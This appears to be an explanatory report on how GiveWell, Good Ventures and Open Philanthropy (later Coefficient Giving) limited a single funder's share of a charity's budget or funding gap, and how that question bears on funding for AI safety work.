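# Limits on how much of a charity's budget one large funder will pay: from GiveWell and Good Ventures to AI safety

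## What is a budget-share cap, and who are the funders involved?

A budget-share cap is a firm or informal limit on the fraction of an organisation's budget that comes from one funder. A charity may set one by turning down money from a donor who already pays for a large part of its work. A funder may set one by declining to provide most of a grantee's income, even when its staff think highly of the grantee and it has the money.

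The main funder is Open Philanthropy, which took the name Coefficient Giving in November 2025. It recommends most of the grants of Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, and it has long been reluctant to supply most of a grantee's budget. Even a charity that its largest funder considers excellent may therefore have to raise much of its budget elsewhere. An earlier version of this question arose between 2013 and 2016, when GiveWell, the charity evaluator that Open Philanthropy grew out of, debated with its donors how much of its favourite charities' costs Good Ventures should pay.

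### GiveWell, Good Ventures and Open Philanthropy

Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld launched GiveWell in 2007. It researches charities and publishes a short list of the best it can find, called its top charities, for donors of any size.

Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz founded Good Ventures in 2011. Tuna had been a reporter at the Wall Street Journal, and Moskovitz had co-founded Facebook and then the software company Asana. The couple aimed to give away most of their net worth within their lifetimes. Tuna joined GiveWell's board that April. In December, she announced in *Guest post from Cari Tuna* $500,000 for the Against Malaria Foundation, which pays for mosquito nets, and $250,000 for the Schistosomiasis Control Initiative, which treats parasitic worm infections. GiveWell ranked them first and second that season.

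The two organisations soon planned to "act as a single team" (Karnofsky 2012, *GiveWell and Good Ventures*). They kept one list of priorities where their interests overlapped, divided up the investigations and put funding requests through a common process. They did not pool their money. Each had full authority over its own funds and would make its own choice if they could not agree, though this had not happened by June 2012. Good Ventures' *Teaming Up With GiveWell* describes the same arrangement, with separate boards and separate decisions.

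A charity on GiveWell's list could expect money from Good Ventures, a foundation that worked alongside GiveWell's analysts, and from many smaller donors who read the analysts' conclusions online. Nobody could tell both groups what to give, so any rule for sharing the cost had to come from Good Ventures deciding what it would do and the smaller donors responding.

Open Philanthropy began in 2011 as GiveWell Labs, a research arm that GiveWell started to look at giving opportunities of any form in any sector. Good Ventures became its funding partner, and GiveWell Labs became the Open Philanthropy Project in 2014. Karnofsky (2017) explained in *The Open Philanthropy Project Is Now an Independent Organization* that its intended audience was a few major philanthropists. Its staff were willing to back debatable work with a large possible payoff, while GiveWell stayed with charities that had strong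 evidence. By 2016 most staff worked on only one of the two projects, and Karnofsky thought the two groups would not have chosen to merge if they had first met then.

They separated on 1 June 2017. GiveWell sold the relevant assets to a new company, Open Philanthropy Project LLC, for $2.65 million, and 15 employees moved across, including Karnofsky. Tuna and Karnofsky stayed on GiveWell's board, though, and Hassenfeld, now GiveWell's sole executive director, joined the new company's board. Tuna and Hassenfeld still held those seats in December 2025, when GiveWell (2017) last updated its page on the relationship. According to the same page, Good Ventures and Coefficient Giving may supply no more than 20 percent of GiveWell's operating expenses, a cap that GiveWell chose for itself.

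Open Philanthropy's staff investigated and recommended grants, and Good Ventures or a donor-advised fund (a charitable account from which a donor directs gifts) paid them. People commonly describe this as Open Philanthropy having "funded" an organisation. Good Ventures has no staff of its own, according to Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*, a 2026 interview with Tuna.

When the organisation changed its name in November 2025, Coefficient Giving (2025) described a move from one main philanthropic partner to several, after directing more than $4 billion since 2014. Its programmes became funds that other donors can join. In an account published the same day, Coefficient Giving (2025) explained that it had intended this from the start, and so had never simply become part of Good Ventures. The organisation directed over $1 billion in 2025, including over $200 million from donors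 other than Good Ventures, chief executive Alexander Berger reported in *2025 Letter from the CEO* (Berger, 2026). Good Ventures therefore still provided roughly four-fifths of the money.

The newer arrangement makes "one funder" somewhat ambiguous. Suppose a grantee receives 40 percent of its income from Good Ventures and another 20 percent from a second donor who also follows Coefficient Giving's advice. No single donor provides more than 40 percent, but the grantee could lose 60 percent if Coefficient Giving's staff lost confidence in it. Whether the grantee exceeds a 50 percent cap depends on whether the cap applies to each donor or to each adviser.

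Funding for GiveWell's recommendations has meanwhile grown much larger. On 30 November 2026, Reid (2026) announced in *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell's Recommendations for 2027–2028* that the total for 2026 through 2028 had reached $4.5 billion. GiveWell will receive $2 billion of this for malaria and make the grants itself, whereas Good Ventures used to pay charities directly on GiveWell's recommendation. GiveWell's 20 percent rule covers the cost of running GiveWell, not the money it passes on. Even with this funding, Reid expects GiveWell to find more good opportunities than it has money for.

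### Funding gaps and funging

A charity's funding gap, also called its room for more funding, is the further money it could use well in a period. *Room for more funding*, a reference entry on the EA Forum, describes the gap as the difference between the money an organisation has and the amount beyond which extra money stops doing enough good. The EA Forum is the discussion site of the effective altruism movement, whose members try to work out how to do the most good with their money and time.

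Returns to extra money usually fall gradually, so someone has to decide how far they may fall before a charity has "enough" and its funding gap counts as closed. For its top charities, GiveWell has started from the total that each charity says it could use productively. This is a sensible place to start, but charities have an interest in giving a high figure, and GiveWell's researchers almost never meet one whose representatives say it has enough.

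GiveWell therefore asks how a charity's activities would change at different levels of unrestricted income, and later compares those plans with what happened. Smile Train, a surgery charity, seemed to be short of surgeons for its core programme, so more money would not have paid for many more of those operations. Estimates of a funding gap can also go out of date as donors give. In late 2009, GiveWell estimated that VillageReach, a health charity, had room for several million dollars over six years. By early 2011, donors had met its short-term need, and it had room for about $1.4 million more over the next several years.

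Funging is when one donor gives less to a charity because another gave more, so the charity gains less than the full amount of the other donor's gift. The word comes from "fungible". If a small donor gives a charity $100 and a foundation responds by cutting its own grant by $60, the charity ends up $40 better off. The other $60 of the small donor's gift in effect pays for whatever the foundation does with the money it saved.

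Something similar can happen inside a single charity. If a donor reserves a gift for one programme and the charity moves its unrestricted money out of that programme, the programme is no bigger than before. GiveWell gives this as a reason to distrust earmarking. In funging, another donor moves the money, and that donor may have entirely different priorities.

GiveWell once said that major foundations mostly avoid questions about room for more funding because, unlike individual donors, they can give enough at once to tie the money to a specific project. When a foundation and many individuals support the same few charities, the situation falls awkwardly between these two cases, because everyone knows the foundation could fill the funding gap alone.

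### Three limits that people confuse

A budget-share cap limits how much of a charity's income comes from one funder. The charity can set the cap by refusing to take too much from one donor, as GiveWell does, or the funder can set it by refusing to provide too much of the charity's income. "They would only pay half" can describe either kind of cap, but it can also describe a funder that pays only part of a funding gap, as Good Ventures came to do with GiveWell's top charities in 2015. When the funder commits to a fixed share of the gap whatever others do, the policy is called splitting. Splitting is not a budget-share cap, because it doesn't limit the funder's share of the charity's income.

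A hypothetical charity needs $4 million for the year and has $1 million from other donors, so its funding gap is $3 million. One large funder is willing to help.

| Policy | Large funder pays | Charity's total | Large funder's share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The charity accepts at most 20 percent of planned expenses from one donor | $0.8 million | $1.8 million | 44 percent |
| The funder will be at most half of total income | $1 million | $2 million | 50 percent |
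| The funder pays half of the funding gap | $1.5 million | $2.5 million | 60 percent |

Under a 50 percent cap, a funder can give $1 million to a charity that receives $1 million from everyone else, because the grant itself counts towards the total. Another dollar would put the funder over half. In general, if other donors give *O* and the funder will provide at most a fraction *c* of income, the largest grant is *O* × *c* / (1 − *c*). With a 40 percent cap, the funder would stop at about $670,000.

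If "half the budget" meant half of the planned $4 million, it would be $2 million, twice as much. The choice of denominator also explains the 44 percent in the table. The charity calculated its 20 percent from planned spending, then raised far less than it planned. A 20 percent cap based on actual income would have allowed only $250,000.

These policies also depend on different facts. Suppose other donors had given $2 million instead of $1 million. The charity's own cap would still be $0.8 million, because its plans have not changed. The funder who splits the remaining gap would now give $1 million. The funder with the 50 percent cap could give up to $2 million and close the gap. In the original example, that funder gave less than the one who split the gap, but here it could give twice as much.

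If a charity has no other donors, splitting produces a grant of $2 million, which is the charity's entire income, while a strict 50 percent cap produces no grant. A funder who applied such a cap without exceptions could never be the first to back a new organisation.

Suppose the charity expands its plans and could now use $6 million well. The split grant rises from $1.5 million to $2.5 million because the gap has grown. The charity's own cap also rises, to $1.2 million, if the larger figure goes into its planned expenses. The funder with the 50 percent cap still pays $1 million, because that cap depends on what others have actually given. The other two grants can grow simply because the charity plans to do more.

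These policies differ enough that an argument for one may not support another. A charity that fears losing its independence has a reason to refuse a large donor's money, but that fear doesn't give the donor a reason to split the gap, since the charity can still end up with 60 percent or all of its income from that donor. A funder who wants small donors to pay a fair share of the cost might favor splitting and not mind providing 60 percent of a charity's income.

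### Why the question matters in AI safety

AI safety is work on preventing advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. Open Philanthropy began funding it in 2015 and still supplies a large part of the field's philanthropic money. In 2024 it committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security, and training and recruiting people to work on them, according to Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*.

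No reliable percentage exists for Coefficient Giving's share of all AI safety philanthropy. Funders define the field differently, and adding up their published totals would count some money twice, because it can pass through more than one funder. The closest thing to a current estimate is a ratio from Lewars (2026), who wrote in *Two Coefficient Givings beat one twice as big* that Coefficient Giving gives more than any other AI safety funder, and at least ten times as much as almost all of them. Jack Lewars runs an advisory service for donors and acknowledges in the essay having an interest in there being more places to send money.

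Even if Coefficient Giving gives ten times as much as another funder, its share of the total depends on how much all the other funders give. If five other funders each gave a tenth as much as Coefficient Giving, its share would be two-thirds. With ten such funders, it would be half.

If Coefficient Giving never supplied more than half of any grantee's income, it could not supply more than half of its grantees' combined income. A funder that provides most of the philanthropic money in a field can therefore keep to a 50% cap only if its grantees have substantial non-philanthropic income, as a university department might, or if it leaves much of its money unspent. A small nonprofit with no fees or government grants has to raise the rest from other philanthropists, and there may not be enough of them. Lewars thinks that, across the causes Coefficient Giving supports, there is often no other funder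 that could take over as a grantee's majority funder if the main one left.

In *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025), Coefficient Giving called efforts to reduce the risks from AI "profoundly underfunded" and urged new philanthropists to enter the field. If a grantee's main funder will pay only up to a certain share of its budget, the amount the grantee can get from that funder may depend on whether those philanthropists arrive.

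## Why did GiveWell limit what Good Ventures could pay of its own budget?

The first limit on Good Ventures' share of a budget in this report is the one GiveWell set for its own budget. In 2013 GiveWell was hiring quickly, partly for GiveWell Labs, the arm that later became Open Philanthropy. Good Ventures wanted that research to help choose its own causes, and might have paid for a large part of it if nobody else would. Both organisations thought this would be a mistake, and GiveWell explained why in a September 2013 blog post, *Balancing support from Good Ventures vs. individuals*.

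### Independence and accountability

GiveWell worried about what would happen if it fell out with Good Ventures. The two agreed on most things at the time, but each wanted to be able to leave. If Good Ventures were paying most of GiveWell's costs, a split would disrupt GiveWell and leave it with a much smaller staff. Relying on Good Ventures could also cause problems long before any split, because an organisation that can't survive without a funder will find it hard to disagree with that funder.

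GiveWell also wanted to stay accountable to individual donors. Its mission was to serve large numbers of them, and if they paid for little of its work, its staff would have less reason to put their needs first. Outsiders might also conclude that GiveWell existed mainly to serve Good Ventures, which could discourage other foundations from using its research.

In October, GiveWell (2013) described how depending on Good Ventures would probably change its work. Staff would put less emphasis on finding proven charities. They might investigate causes that Good Ventures found more promising than they did, and write more for foundations with professional staff than for individuals. These changes wouldn't require any pressure from Good Ventures, because GiveWell would naturally focus more on its largest funder.

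GiveWell could protect itself against a break with Good Ventures by finding four other foundations of similar size, even if it had no small donors. But it needed money from individuals to stay accountable to them.

### How the limit worked

GiveWell first worked out the core budget it would have without Good Ventures. It meant to keep this budget reasonable for the amount of money it moved to charities from other donors, and to raise about 80 percent of the budget from those donors. If Good Ventures left, GiveWell would have to replace about a fifth of its core funding, which it hoped to do before having to cut anything.

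Good Ventures could pay separately for work that GiveWell could stop without serious harm, such as hiring consultants to advise on a particular cause. Generalist staff mostly stayed in the core budget because losing them would do the most harm.

The separate grants had no percentage limit. Suppose GiveWell had a core budget of $1 million and spent another $1 million on temporary research. Good Ventures could pay $200,000 of the core budget and all of the research, which would be 60 percent of the total. GiveWell's permanent staff would still be fairly safe if Good Ventures left, but it would be harder to argue that GiveWell worked mainly for individuals.

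In October 2013, GiveWell projected core expenses of about $1.2 million over twelve months, up from about $550,000 in 2012. It had doubled its staff to ten since January and left room in the budget for four more. It expected only about $850,000 in revenue, which would leave it about $350,000 short. It wasn't in danger of insolvency, because it had about $900,000 in reserves.

Good Ventures was due to provide $240,000 of the core budget and about $100,000 more for specialised research. The $240,000 was 20 percent of core expenses but 28 percent of expected core revenue. If Good Ventures had also filled the gap between that revenue and core expenses, it would have paid for 49 percent of core expenses.

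GiveWell hadn't decided whether it would ask Good Ventures for more money or hire fewer people if other donors failed to fill the gap. A year later, GiveWell (2014) said that if fundraising failed, it would probably slow down hiring first, then ask Good Ventures for more money, and then lay off staff. So GiveWell would probably have exceeded the cap before it laid anyone off.

This was sensible, but it gave other donors a reason not to give. One reader of the October post liked GiveWell's work but declined to donate because they expected Good Ventures or another big donor to fill any gap. The reader also doubted that small donors were a good influence because, in the reader's view, they tend to object to high salaries and so push charities into hiring worse people.

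By December the projected gap had shrunk to about $100,000. GiveWell kept asking for money anyway, partly because much of the new revenue came from a few very large donors. The founders thought people who trusted them could do the most good by supporting GiveWell directly. They expected Good Ventures and other major donors to fund many of the best opportunities GiveWell found, but Good Ventures couldn't diversify GiveWell's donor base by giving more.

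### Could a contract have done the same job?

Jonathan Kaufelt, a reader of the September post, suggested that GiveWell negotiate a form of "palimony" under which it could leave with guaranteed funding for a set number of years if the two organisations disagreed. GiveWell could then grow faster on Good Ventures' money without risking collapse. GiveWell had already discussed the idea with Good Ventures. The reply was that a sufficiently precise agreement would partly address the danger of a break, but would not improve accountability to individuals and would cost Good Ventures much more.

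That December, the philosopher William MacAskill, a co-founder of the effective altruism movement, proposed a way to deal with both problems. Good Ventures would put about $5 million into a separate fund, which would match each dollar others gave to GiveWell until the money ran out. Good Ventures couldn't withdraw the money while GiveWell existed, and GiveWell would still have to persuade other donors to give.

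GiveWell replied that a one-to-one match would make Good Ventures half of its support, which was too high. A match of one dollar for every four would lower that share, but if Good Ventures also promised to give nothing outside the fund, GiveWell could not ask it for more in an emergency. In the October figures, other donors were expected to give about $620,000, so a one-to-four match would have added $155,000, less than the $240,000 Good Ventures was already planning to give. GiveWell wanted both a low share from Good Ventures and the option of emergency support, which a binding contract could hardly provide together.

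### Berger's dissent

Alexander Berger, who now runs Coefficient Giving, worked at GiveWell in 2013 and publicly disagreed with its founders. In a comment on the October post, he wrote that he saw no problem with seeking more money from Good Ventures than the founders planned to.

Berger split the core budget roughly in half, with $600,000 for charity recommendations and $600,000 for GiveWell Labs. Thirty individuals were expected to give $420,000, and institutions other than Good Ventures another $200,000. If all of that money went to charity recommendations, which these donors mostly used, it would cover the $600,000. The whole $350,000 gap would then be in the GiveWell Labs budget. Berger thought Good Ventures could reasonably pay for more of the Labs research because it would use that research sooner than individuals would.

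Another commenter, Ian Turner, pointed out that GiveWell's traditional research hadn't produced a new top charity for a couple of years, and that mosquito nets might soon run out of room for more funding, so individual donors might need GiveWell Labs as well. Berger agreed that GiveWell Labs would appeal to them in the long run, but still didn't think it would be especially bad for Good Ventures to pay a larger portion in the meantime.

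Berger's accounting addresses the worry about accountability well, since the people who use each kind of research would pay for it. It does less to address the worry that Good Ventures might leave, because GiveWell's new analysts were meant to work on both kinds. If Good Ventures paid for the half of an analyst's time that went to GiveWell Labs and then left, GiveWell would have to replace half the analyst's salary or lose the analyst.

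Berger hadn't changed his mind by December 2014. In GiveWell's *Staff members' personal donations*, he wrote that there was no particular problem with large donors, especially Good Ventures, covering most of GiveWell's operating costs, since they also accounted for most of the money it moved. He still planned to give GiveWell 10 percent of his own donation. He disliked that GiveWell was asking a few large donors to give to it instead of to its top charities. He would have preferred everyone who used the research to pay a small part of its cost, which he put at about 5 percent of the money moved to top charities.

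### What does a donor achieve by displacing Good Ventures?

If Good Ventures would have filled any gap in GiveWell's budget anyway, a small donor's gift to GiveWell might not pay for any extra research. Carl Shulman, a researcher who blogs about effective altruism, discussed this problem in December 2013.

Shulman had just argued, in *Thoughts on GiveWell's 2013 recommendations* (2013), that research was becoming a better use of money. GiveWell had stopped recommending the Against Malaria Foundation because the charity was slow to spend its reserves, and the remaining choices looked weaker. Donors were also giving more money on GiveWell's advice, so any improvement in the advice was worth more. If GiveWell directed over $20 million a year in donations and spent 5 percent of that on research, Shulman would rather it spent 10 percent.

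Nine days later, in *How to think about displacing Good Ventures in funding GiveWell Labs?* (2013), Shulman considered what happens if a donor gives GiveWell $1,000 and Good Ventures responds by giving $1,000 less. GiveWell does the same amount of research, and Good Ventures keeps the $1,000. At the time, Good Ventures was investing most of its money until it had better information about where to give. The donor has in effect saved $1,000 for future grants that Good Ventures will choose.

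Shulman compared this with putting the $1,000 in a donor-advised fund. Good Ventures could invest more cheaply because of its size, but the donor would lose control of the money, which matters if they might later disagree with Good Ventures. Signalling and incentives also affect the comparison. Shulman concluded that people who firmly planned to follow GiveWell's and Good Ventures' recommendations anyway had good reason to support GiveWell, even if their gifts didn't increase the amount of research.

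In October, GiveWell had described a different kind of funging. It believed that, in the past, a dollar given to GiveWell had mostly freed another donor to give a dollar to its top charities. That dollar would then pay for nets or cash transfers now, rather than for whatever Good Ventures chose later. The right description depended on who would otherwise have filled the gap. If Good Ventures had strictly refused to pay more than 20 percent of GiveWell's budget, a small donor's gift couldn't have displaced its money.

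### Half of Open Philanthropy's costs, then all of them

In June 2015, GiveWell's staff presented a new rule to its board, set out in *Explanation of change in our request for funding from Good Ventures*. They would keep asking Good Ventures for 20 percent of the cost of work on top charities, but would ask for 50 percent of the cost of the Open Philanthropy Project. They planned to request about $1.2 million that year. The year before, Good Ventures had given $240,000 in general support, plus donated office space and a separate research grant.

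GiveWell announced the change that August in *Change in our fundraising policy for the Open Philanthropy Project*. It explained that the project had been a small part of the budget in October 2013 and now accounted for about half of operating expenses. This doesn't fit well with Berger's estimate that the project already accounted for half in 2013, though he called that figure rough. GiveWell had now adopted something like his approach, with separate accounts for the two kinds of work and a larger contribution from Good Ventures to the kind it used most.

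When costs were split evenly between Open Philanthropy and the rest of GiveWell, the new rule allowed Good Ventures to pay 35 percent of the total. That limit would rise if Open Philanthropy grew faster than the rest. By December 2015, GiveWell (2015) estimated that Open Philanthropy accounted for 70 percent of expenses, which raised the limit to 41 percent. GiveWell expected Good Ventures to contribute $1.8 million towards a budget of $4.9 million, or about 37 percent. The gap between the limit and the expected contribution may come from the office that the two organisations shared. Good Ventures paid for it, and its value counted towards Good Ventures' share, according to GiveWell's *The Open Philanthropy Project* (2015). The extra cost of Good Ventures' own preferences about location and furniture didn't count.

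The 50 percent limit lasted less than a year. GiveWell asked Good Ventures to pay all of Open Philanthropy's costs from April 2016, as Open Philanthropy and GiveWell prepared to separate. After the separation in 2017, the 20 percent limit applied to everything GiveWell spent on its own operations.

### The single donor cap

The June 2015 board paper also proposed that no individual could provide more than 10 percent of GiveWell's total expenses. This limit affected only one past donation, but it meant giving away about $250,000 of unrestricted money. GiveWell later set the limit at 20 percent for every donor, whether a person or an institution, and now calls it the single donor cap.

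GiveWell can accept money above the cap because it can pass the excess on to the charities it recommends. In early 2018 a donor gave GiveWell $2.1 million, when its budget for the year was $4.9 million. According to GiveWell's *Allocation of discretionary funds from Q2 2018* (2018), the board kept $1.0 million for operations and set aside $1.1 million for grants. A charity that doesn't make grants would have to turn down the extra money or exceed its cap.

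The cap applies to each donor separately, so a few donors can still provide most of the money. GiveWell (2018) reported that two donors had each supplied 14 percent of its 2017 revenue, another 69 had supplied 48 percent, and more than 4,000 people had supplied the remaining 24 percent. In 2020, donors who gave over $100,000 provided about 84 percent of GiveWell's unrestricted funding. GiveWell could probably survive losing any one of these donors, but this is not the broad support from individuals that it wanted in 2013.

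The board also loosened the rule in July 2019, allowing one source to cover 20 percent of two years' expenses, according to GiveWell's *Resolutions for Board Vote* (2020). A gift that arrived in January 2020 still exceeded the limit, and the board moved about $1.7 million of it to grants.

A separate "excess assets" policy limits how much GiveWell can save. GiveWell aims to have enough money that, at any point in the next 12 months, it could keep operating for another 12 (GiveWell 2011). With expenses of $30,000 a month and no expected income, it would need $720,000. The board sets aside anything above the required amount for grants. In June 2018 the excess was $1.8 million, on top of the $1.1 million GiveWell had moved under the single donor cap.

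GiveWell's *What If We Have Extra?* reports that the two policies together moved more than $140 million to grants between 2018 and 2023, over twice what GiveWell spent on its operations in those years. It is hard to say how much of this was due to the cap, because GiveWell usually takes any excess assets from its largest donations, which also brings those donors under 20 percent (GiveWell, *Unrestricted Fund*).

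GiveWell's operations had therefore become fairly safe by 2023, when Open Philanthropy warned that its support would keep falling from the $350 million it gave in 2022. In GiveWell's *Responses to Board comments* (2023), staff expected no difficulty in paying for operations, because they had more than enough funding even without Open Philanthropy's 20 percent. GiveWell's grants were more vulnerable to the decline. With less money coming in, it was requiring programmes to be at least ten times as cost-effective as giving people cash, up from the six times it had once expected.

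Support for the grants has since recovered. GiveWell's *Scaling Our Impact, with Support from a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026) reports that Coefficient Giving raised its near-term commitment for them to $1 billion in July 2026. Based on GiveWell's 2024 expenses of about $21 million, the cap would let Coefficient Giving pay only a little over $4 million towards operations.

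## How did Good Ventures come to fund only half of a gap?

GiveWell could limit how much of GiveWell's own budget Good Ventures paid by asking it for less. It had no such control over the funding of its top charities, which Good Ventures and thousands of other donors wanted to support. Each donor could save money by letting the others give first.

### The giver's dilemma

In *Donor coordination and the “giver’s dilemma”* (2014), GiveWell imagined two donors, Alice and Bob, who are each willing to fill a charity's whole funding gap. If either learns that the other plans to fill it, they can give their own money to something else. This gives both donors a reason to wait and no reason to be honest about their plans.

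Suppose the gap is $1 million and each donor has $1 million to give. Filling the gap is worth 10 points to each of them, whoever pays. Each donor also has a second-choice charity, where $1 million is worth 6 points to that donor and nothing to the other. Money given beyond the gap is worth nothing to either. Alice's points come first in each cell.

| | Bob fills the gap | Bob holds back |
|---|---|---|
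| Alice fills the gap | 10, 10 | 10, 16 |
| Alice holds back | 16, 10 | 6, 6 |

Alice does better by holding back if Bob is going to fill the gap, and by filling it herself if he isn't. This differs from a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by holding back whatever the other does. Alice gains by convincing Bob that she isn't interested in the charity, even if it's her favourite, because he will then do better by filling the gap himself.

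If neither donor can predict what the other will do, both may hold back. In the game's symmetric equilibrium, each fills the gap 40 percent of the time. At that rate, the other does equally well by giving or holding back, and each averages 10 points. The charity gets nothing 36 percent of the time, and 16 percent of the time both donors pay, which wastes $1 million.

GiveWell's ideal solution was for Alice and Bob to be honest and pay half each. Each would get 10 points from the filled gap and 3 from the $500,000 they had left. Together they would get 26 points, no more than if one of them paid for everything, but neither would lose out by being honest.

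Michelle Hutchinson, commenting on GiveWell's post, pointed out that the conflict arises only if the donors don't trust each other's judgement. If they did trust it, they wouldn't mind which of them paid. In the example, if Alice valued Bob's second choice as much as he did, she would get 16 points even if she filled the gap herself.

### Announcing grants before other donors give

Good Ventures could have discussed fair shares with a few large foundations, but it couldn't negotiate with thousands of individual donors. Those donors give mostly in December, so Good Ventures could easily have waited to see how much they gave.

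In *Our Giving Season Plans* (2013), Good Ventures explained why it had decided against filling whatever gap other donors left. GiveWell wanted the Deworm the World Initiative, which helps governments treat schoolchildren for parasitic worms, to raise at least $2 million. If other donors gave $1.2 million, Good Ventures could "top up" the total with $800,000 in January. But each $1,000 from an individual would then reduce Good Ventures' grant by $1,000, until other donors' gifts reached $2 million. Good Ventures was uncomfortable that it, rather than the charity, might benefit from these gifts.

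Good Ventures instead announced its grants at the start of the season and promised not to top them up. The grants totalled $4.25 million for three charities, around 75 percent of the minimum that GiveWell wanted those charities to raise. Good Ventures still based the amount partly on a conservative forecast of what individuals would give, but nobody could reduce a grant that season by giving.

Good Ventures also offered up to $5 million in matching funds to GiveDirectly, which sends cash to very poor households in Kenya and Uganda. The aim was to bring in new donors. Good Ventures would match gifts of up to $100,000 per donor and keep any money that donors didn't match. GiveDirectly raised more than $5 million in two months and received the full match.

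In 2014, Good Ventures again announced its grants early. It would give the four top charities a total of $13.25 million, and it told donors that it didn't intend to give the charities more for several months (Good Ventures 2014). It wanted them to build a wide base of support, so it hadn't tried to close their funding gaps alone. GiveWell added in *Our updated top charities* that Good Ventures might make further grants in response to new evidence about a charity, but not to news about other donors' giving.

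Waiting would have had a large effect that year, because GiveWell expected Good Ventures to give slightly more than all individual donors combined. Good Ventures could probably have brought every charity to the exact target GiveWell had set. If someone had given $1,000 to the Against Malaria Foundation because they preferred it, Good Ventures would have had $1,000 more for the other charities, so the donor would in effect have supported GiveWell's overall allocation.

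GiveWell also decided not to post frequent updates on how much each charity had raised, because donors might use them to cancel out each other's gifts. It would make an announcement only when a charity was sure to reach its "maximum", the point beyond which GiveWell thought more money would do much less good.

None of this prevented funging from one year to the next. A charity that raised a lot in 2014 might get less from Good Ventures in 2015. GiveWell accepted this because it couldn't predict donors' behaviour well and because circumstances changed so much between years that the effect of any one gift would be very indirect.

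### The compromise over the Schistosomiasis Control Initiative

In 2014 a donor privately told GiveWell that they planned to give $1 million to the Schistosomiasis Control Initiative (SCI). GiveWell put SCI's maximum at $6.3 million. The donor was more enthusiastic and put it at $8.3 million.

GiveWell could have counted the gift towards its own maximum and recommended that much less from everyone else. SCI would then have ended up with about $6.3 million, the same as without the donor, so telling GiveWell about the plan would have cancelled the gift's whole effect on SCI. If the donor had kept the plan secret and given at the end of the season, SCI would have ended up with about $7.3 million.

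They agreed on the midpoint, $6.8 million. The $1 million gift would therefore raise SCI's total by $500,000, and the other half would displace money from donors who followed GiveWell's advice. GiveWell expected SCI to have $6 million, including $3 million from Good Ventures, so SCI needed another $0.8 million. GiveWell rounded this up and asked individuals for $1 million, so SCI did slightly better in practice than the agreement implied.

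A reader, David Barry, worked out several alternatives. One was to average the two opinions about SCI's maximum, weighted by how much money each side was directing, which gave about $6.77 million, almost the same as GiveWell's answer. But if the donor had claimed that SCI could use $25 million, a $1 million gift would have raised the target by $4.35 million. GiveWell's method doesn't reward exaggeration in this way, because it compares what SCI would receive if the donor was open with what it would receive if the donor was secretive. Under that method, the target can't rise by more than half of the gift.

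Later that month, GiveWell offered the same terms to any donor who thought one of its maximums was too low. The offer affected how GiveWell distributed money that other people had left to its discretion. GiveWell was reluctant to offset a gift just because it preferred a different charity, but much more willing to once the charity had as much money as it could use. Someone who gives extra to the Against Malaria Foundation presumably likes the charity more than GiveWell does, but may not want it to have money it can't spend well.

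### Funging, matching and splitting

The funding gaps were much larger by November 2015. A year earlier, GiveDirectly had a gap of about $40 million and the other three top charities had about $18 million together. In *Our updated top charities for giving season 2015* (2015), GiveWell reported that it now thought GiveDirectly could use over $80 million and the others over $100 million. Good Ventures asked GiveWell how much it should give.

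In *Good Ventures and giving now vs. later* (2015), GiveWell gave reasons for Good Ventures not to fill every recommended charity's funding gap. If Good Ventures did, GiveWell would stop recommending those charities to individuals, who were likely to give them tens of millions of dollars that year and perhaps much more in future. Good Ventures might also get a reputation for filling the whole gap whenever it found something good, which would give other donors a reason to avoid the causes it liked.

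GiveWell considered three approaches, which it called funging, matching and splitting. Their effects are easiest to compare for a hypothetical charity with a $10 million funding gap.

| Approach | If others give $3 million | If others give $6 million | What another $1,000 gift adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Funging: Good Ventures fills whatever gap remains | Good Ventures gives $7 million; total $10 million | Good Ventures gives $4 million; total $10 million | Nothing |
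| Matching: Good Ventures gives $1 for each $1 from others | Good Ventures gives $3 million; total $6 million | Good Ventures gives $6 million; total $12 million | $2,000 |
| Splitting: Good Ventures gives half of the original gap | Good Ventures gives $5 million; total $8 million | Good Ventures gives $5 million; total $11 million | $1,000 |

Funging guarantees that the charity gets what it needs, but it gives other donors no reason to help. GiveWell thought most individual donors wouldn't notice this unless told. It intended to tell them, because it didn't want its recommendations to appeal only to people who misunderstood them. A vaguer plan to make sure the gap always got filled would have had the same problem.

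Jamie Cassidy, commenting on GiveWell's recommendations, thought GiveWell was exaggerating the danger. At worst, a donor would free up money for Good Ventures, which might be fine if Good Ventures spent it well. Karnofsky replied that Good Ventures' portfolio included controversial grants that made many of the donors he had spoken to uncomfortable. He thought the case for GiveWell's top charities was much more concrete, and he didn't want their supporters to end up supporting the whole portfolio by default.

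Another reader noted that this would have been less of a problem if Good Ventures had set aside a fixed sum for the top charities, because any of its money that a donor displaced would still have reached those charities later.

Matching gives other donors a strong reason to contribute, but it also lets them decide how much Good Ventures gives and to which charities. According to GiveWell's records, donors other than Good Ventures gave $19.4 million to GiveDirectly and $1.1 million to Deworm the World in 2015. A one-to-one match would have sent GiveDirectly about 18 times as much of Good Ventures' money as Deworm the World, although GiveWell estimated that Deworm the World's programme was about ten times as cost-effective. Donors might have chosen differently if offered a match, but there is no particular reason to expect that they would have chosen what GiveWell thought best. The 2013 match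 avoided most of this risk because it covered only one charity and stopped at $5 million.

Splitting doesn't change other donors' incentives, but the charity may still get too little, or too much if others give more than their share. GiveWell chose this approach for 2015 because it was simple and avoided the worst problems of the other two, though it didn't think the result was close to ideal.

Splitting isn't perfectly neutral over several years either, because GiveWell subtracted the money a charity already had when it estimated the next gap. If a charity still held a donor's $1,000 at the next review, its gap would be $1,000 smaller and Good Ventures' half would be $500 smaller.

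### The 2015 formula

GiveWell made an exception for the most valuable funding gaps. It cared more about making sure somebody filled these than about other donors' incentives, so it wanted Good Ventures to pay for all of them. It put two kinds of gap in this "must-fund" category:

- *Capacity-relevant* gaps were for money that would help a charity develop. For example, $6.5 million would let the Against Malaria Foundation work in a fifth country with a fifth partner, and so show whether it could expand.
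- *Incentive* gaps made sure that each top charity received at least $1 million, which gave other charities a reason to try to meet GiveWell's standards.

The rest were mostly *execution* gaps, for doing more of the same work, which GiveWell divided into levels. Without its level 1 money, a charity would probably have to hold back some of its work in the coming year. Adding the level 2 money gave it about an 80 percent chance of not being held back by lack of funds, and adding level 3 raised that to about 95 percent.

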